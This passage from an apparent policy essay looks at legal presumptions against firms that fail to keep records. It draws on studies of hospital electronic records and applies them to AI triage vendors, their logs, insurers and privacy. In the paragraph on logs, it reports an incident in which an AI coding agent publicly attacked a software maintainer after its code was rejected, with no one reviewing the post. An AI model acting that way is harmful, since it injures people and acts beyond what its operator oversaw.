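Courts have had mixed reactions to the proposal. Porat and Stein cite a 1994 Alaska ruling that a hospital's careless breach of its duty to retain records justified shifting the burden of proof on malpractice. Four years later, the Supreme Court of California refused to let an injured child bring a separate claim against a hospital that had allegedly destroyed records of the birth. One of the judges' concerns was that nobody could know what the missing records would have shown, and therefore whether losing them had done any harm. That objection applies much more to a claim for damages than to a shifted burden, which doesn't require a judge to put a monetary value on the lost records.

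Stein (2014) later applied the idea to a Florida case about a neurologist whose patient became quadriplegic and died. He argued that the neurologist should have to produce convincing evidence that he did not cause those injuries, or be held liable for the whole death. Under this rule, as under the EU's presumptions, a defendant who did no harm may be unable to prove it.

### What hospitals did when courts opened their records

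The best evidence on how record-keepers respond to lawsuits comes from American hospitals. Between 1996 and 2007, 13 states adopted court rules on the use of electronic records in discovery. Before that, lawyers on both sides had often agreed to leave such records out. In *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, Miller and Tucker (2011) followed 3,712 hospitals from 1994 to 2007. They compared adoption of electronic medical records before and after each state changed its rules, using hospitals in other states to account for national trends. In an average year, 3.3% of the hospitals without electronic records decided to adopt them. The new rules lowered that figure by 1.1 percentage points, or a third.

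Miller and Tucker tested whether something else could explain the drop. They found no effect when they pretended that each state had changed its rules one, two or three years earlier. The rules didn't reduce purchases of financial or business software, which creates no medical evidence, but they did reduce purchases of systems for ordering drugs and tests. Most of the rules seem to have come out of disputes in the financial industry, so hospitals probably didn't prompt them.

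The effect was stronger among small hospitals and in states with large malpractice payments for the kinds of mistake that electronic records can reveal or prevent. The fear had some basis. In one lawsuit, a patient left quadriplegic by surgery first blamed the surgeon, but electronic time-stamps then cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been present for the whole operation. Industry specialists told Miller and Tucker that computer and forensic experts raise the cost of a hospital's legal team by about half.

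The true effect could be much smaller or larger than a third, because the margin of error is wide and ten of the 13 states changed their rules in 2006 or 2007, the last two years of the data. The study also measured whether hospitals bought the systems, not what they recorded in them. Some hospitals that bought them reportedly kept duplicate paper records, or paid for custom software to limit what went into the legal record.

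The rules made it riskier for a hospital to have records but no riskier to lack them. Several states even protected parties that lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of their systems. The hospitals were therefore in much the same position as the invented vendor when families must prove causation, and they responded as predicted in the table. This is good evidence that giving patients better access to records can lead firms to create fewer of them. It is only indirect evidence for a presumption, since none of the rules penalised a hospital for having no records.

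The response was also temporary. In 2009 Congress began paying doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records, and nearly all American hospitals now have them.

Hospitals may also have overestimated the danger. Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan (2020), in *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes*, studied 7,411 malpractice claims filed against 161 Florida hospitals between 1999 and 2007. Claims ended about four months (12%) sooner if the hospital was using electronic records at the time of the alleged mistake. The difference seems to come from quicker discovery, especially in claims that patients abandoned or that never became lawsuits. A clear record may have persuaded some patients that they had no case. A firm would benefit from logs that did the same, although the study doesn't show whether hospitals paid less.

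German hospitals would be a better test of whether a presumption improves records. German courts have long held gaps in a patient's file against the hospital, under rules now in the Civil Code, but there seems to be no study of whether hospitals took fuller notes as a result. Comparing American states before and after they accepted lost-chance claims would reveal little about record-keeping, because those reforms changed what a patient could recover but not which side loses when a document is missing.

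### Logs that clear the firm that kept them

A presumption gives the vendor a reason to produce logs that clear its tool, whether or not they are accurate. If the vendor with 100 claims could design a log that always cleared its tool, and a court accepted it, the vendor would pay nothing. It could do this without forging anything, by choosing what to record.

Yao describes a case where the choice of what to log would matter. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after the project rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to other developers and write blog posts, but hadn't reviewed the attack before it went online. If the agent's developer logged only the operator's instructions, the operator would look responsible for everything. A log that also included the agent's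 steps could show that the agent chose the attack without asking anyone.

*Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) analyses courts in which the parties can distort the evidence about how careful they were. It finds that the ordinary civil standard of proof, combined with rules that exclude some kinds of evidence, can still give people the right incentives to take care. The same rules can also lead to bad outcomes, and telling judges who bears the burden of proof helps to avoid them. This suggests that courts applying a presumption should also limit which logs they accept. A court could require the vendor to show that its logging system also records the tool's errors, for example by running scans with known cancers through the tool and checking the entries.

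Automatic records are harder to falsify after the event than records people write themselves. Miller and Tucker mention reports of nurses who missed their rounds during an emergency and later filled in the paper chart as if they had made them. An electronic system would expose this. But automatic records can mislead too. When a radiologist in Arizona opened a patient's file to prepare for questioning under oath, the system's stamp on the file made it look as if he had altered it.

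Lawmakers would also have to decide which firm must keep which record, or each firm will say the job belonged to another. They could start from *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), which divides an AI system into layers that people shaped on purpose: the goal it learned to pursue, its training, its deployment, the user's request, and the monitoring after release. Hilbert would trace responsibility for a harm through these layers, though he lists proving fault inside an opaque model as one of the remaining gaps. A presumption could follow the same divisions. In the invented pipeline, the model firm would answer for missing records of the model's version and training, the vendor for missing records of the score, and the hospital for missing records of the threshold it set. Each would face a presumption only about the step whose record it failed to keep.

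If lawmakers combined the presumption with Yao's proposed logging duty, a missing log would help prove fault as well as causation. A recent California law already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence.

### More lawsuits, small firms and privacy

The table assumes that 100 families sue under every rule, but a presumption would attract more claims. Hay and Spier point out that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay something to avoid the cost of proving its innocence, so people with bad claims may sue for a settlement. If clearing the tool costs the vendor $20,000, a bad claim is worth roughly that much. That is small compared with $1,000,000, but it would add up if every patient with a late diagnosis filed such a claim. Requiring families to present some evidence that the tool was involved, as the EU's disclosure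 rules do, would discourage the weakest claims.

Even failed claims can also change how people work. *How Do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* found that after an allegation, emergency doctors in Florida handled 9% fewer discharges and spent 5% more on treating each one. The effects were similar whether the claim ended in payment or the patient dropped it. A presumption against vendors wouldn't apply to doctors directly, but it might make vendors defensive too. If a triage tool's maker has to pay for missed cancers but not for false alarms, it has a reason to rank more scans as urgent, and a queue with half its scans ranked urgent is of little use. Hospitals would notice this, and it would appear in the logs.

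The rule would be harder on small firms. The hospitals that Miller and Tucker found most reluctant were the small ones, perhaps because they lacked the lawyers and technical staff to prepare electronic evidence. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that rules written for a new technology tend to protect the large companies that help to shape them, and that general legal principles usually work well enough. This is a fair argument against a long statutory list of what every AI system must record. It is much weaker against a presumption that judges apply to anyone who carelessly fails to keep evidence, because that is a general principle at least as old as Lord Mansfield's maxim. Many of the records an expert would need also cost little to keep.

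The incentive may not work on a small firm that can't pay the damages. If the vendor with 100 claims is worth $10 million, it goes bankrupt whether it owes $40 million or $100 million, and its owners lose the same amount. A presumption therefore gives them no added financial reason to keep logs.

Privacy is a reason not to keep everything. Replaying a case requires storing the scan, the report and the messages between systems for years, perhaps at several companies, and thieves could steal any of the copies. Privacy law can also discourage useful records. Adoption of electronic records was 24% lower in states with stricter medical privacy laws than the federal minimum, according to research by Miller and Tucker that the University of Virginia publicised. A sensible presumption would not penalise a firm for deleting records the law required it to delete. The hospital could also keep the patient's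 scan, as it usually does, while the vendor keeps the software version, the settings and the score under a case number that doesn't identify the patient.

### Leaving it to insurers

Some scholars prefer private insurance to new legal rules, and Dickinson cites such a proposal for AI. An insurer that covers a triage tool could inspect it, charge more for a risky one and refuse to cover a vendor that keeps no logs. Insurers can also revise their terms every year, which legislatures can't.

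But an insurer wants to pay fewer claims, and whether logs help depends on who bears the burden of proof. As long as families must prove causation, the insurer of the vendor with 100 claims also saves $40 million if there are no logs. Miller and Tucker quote an insurer that sold hospitals help with requests for electronic evidence, promising to limit what the hospitals handed over "instead of opening additional doors of risk". That is a reasonable service to sell, but it won't give patients better evidence.

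With a presumption in place, an insurer would pay $100 million for a vendor without logs and $40 million for one with accurate logs, so it could offer a much lower premium to vendors that keep accurate logs. If insurance were compulsory, the owners of a vendor worth $10 million would pay for missing logs through higher premiums every year instead of escaping liability through bankruptcy. The insurer would also have its own reason to check the logs, since it would have to pay the full $100 million if a court found them unreliable.
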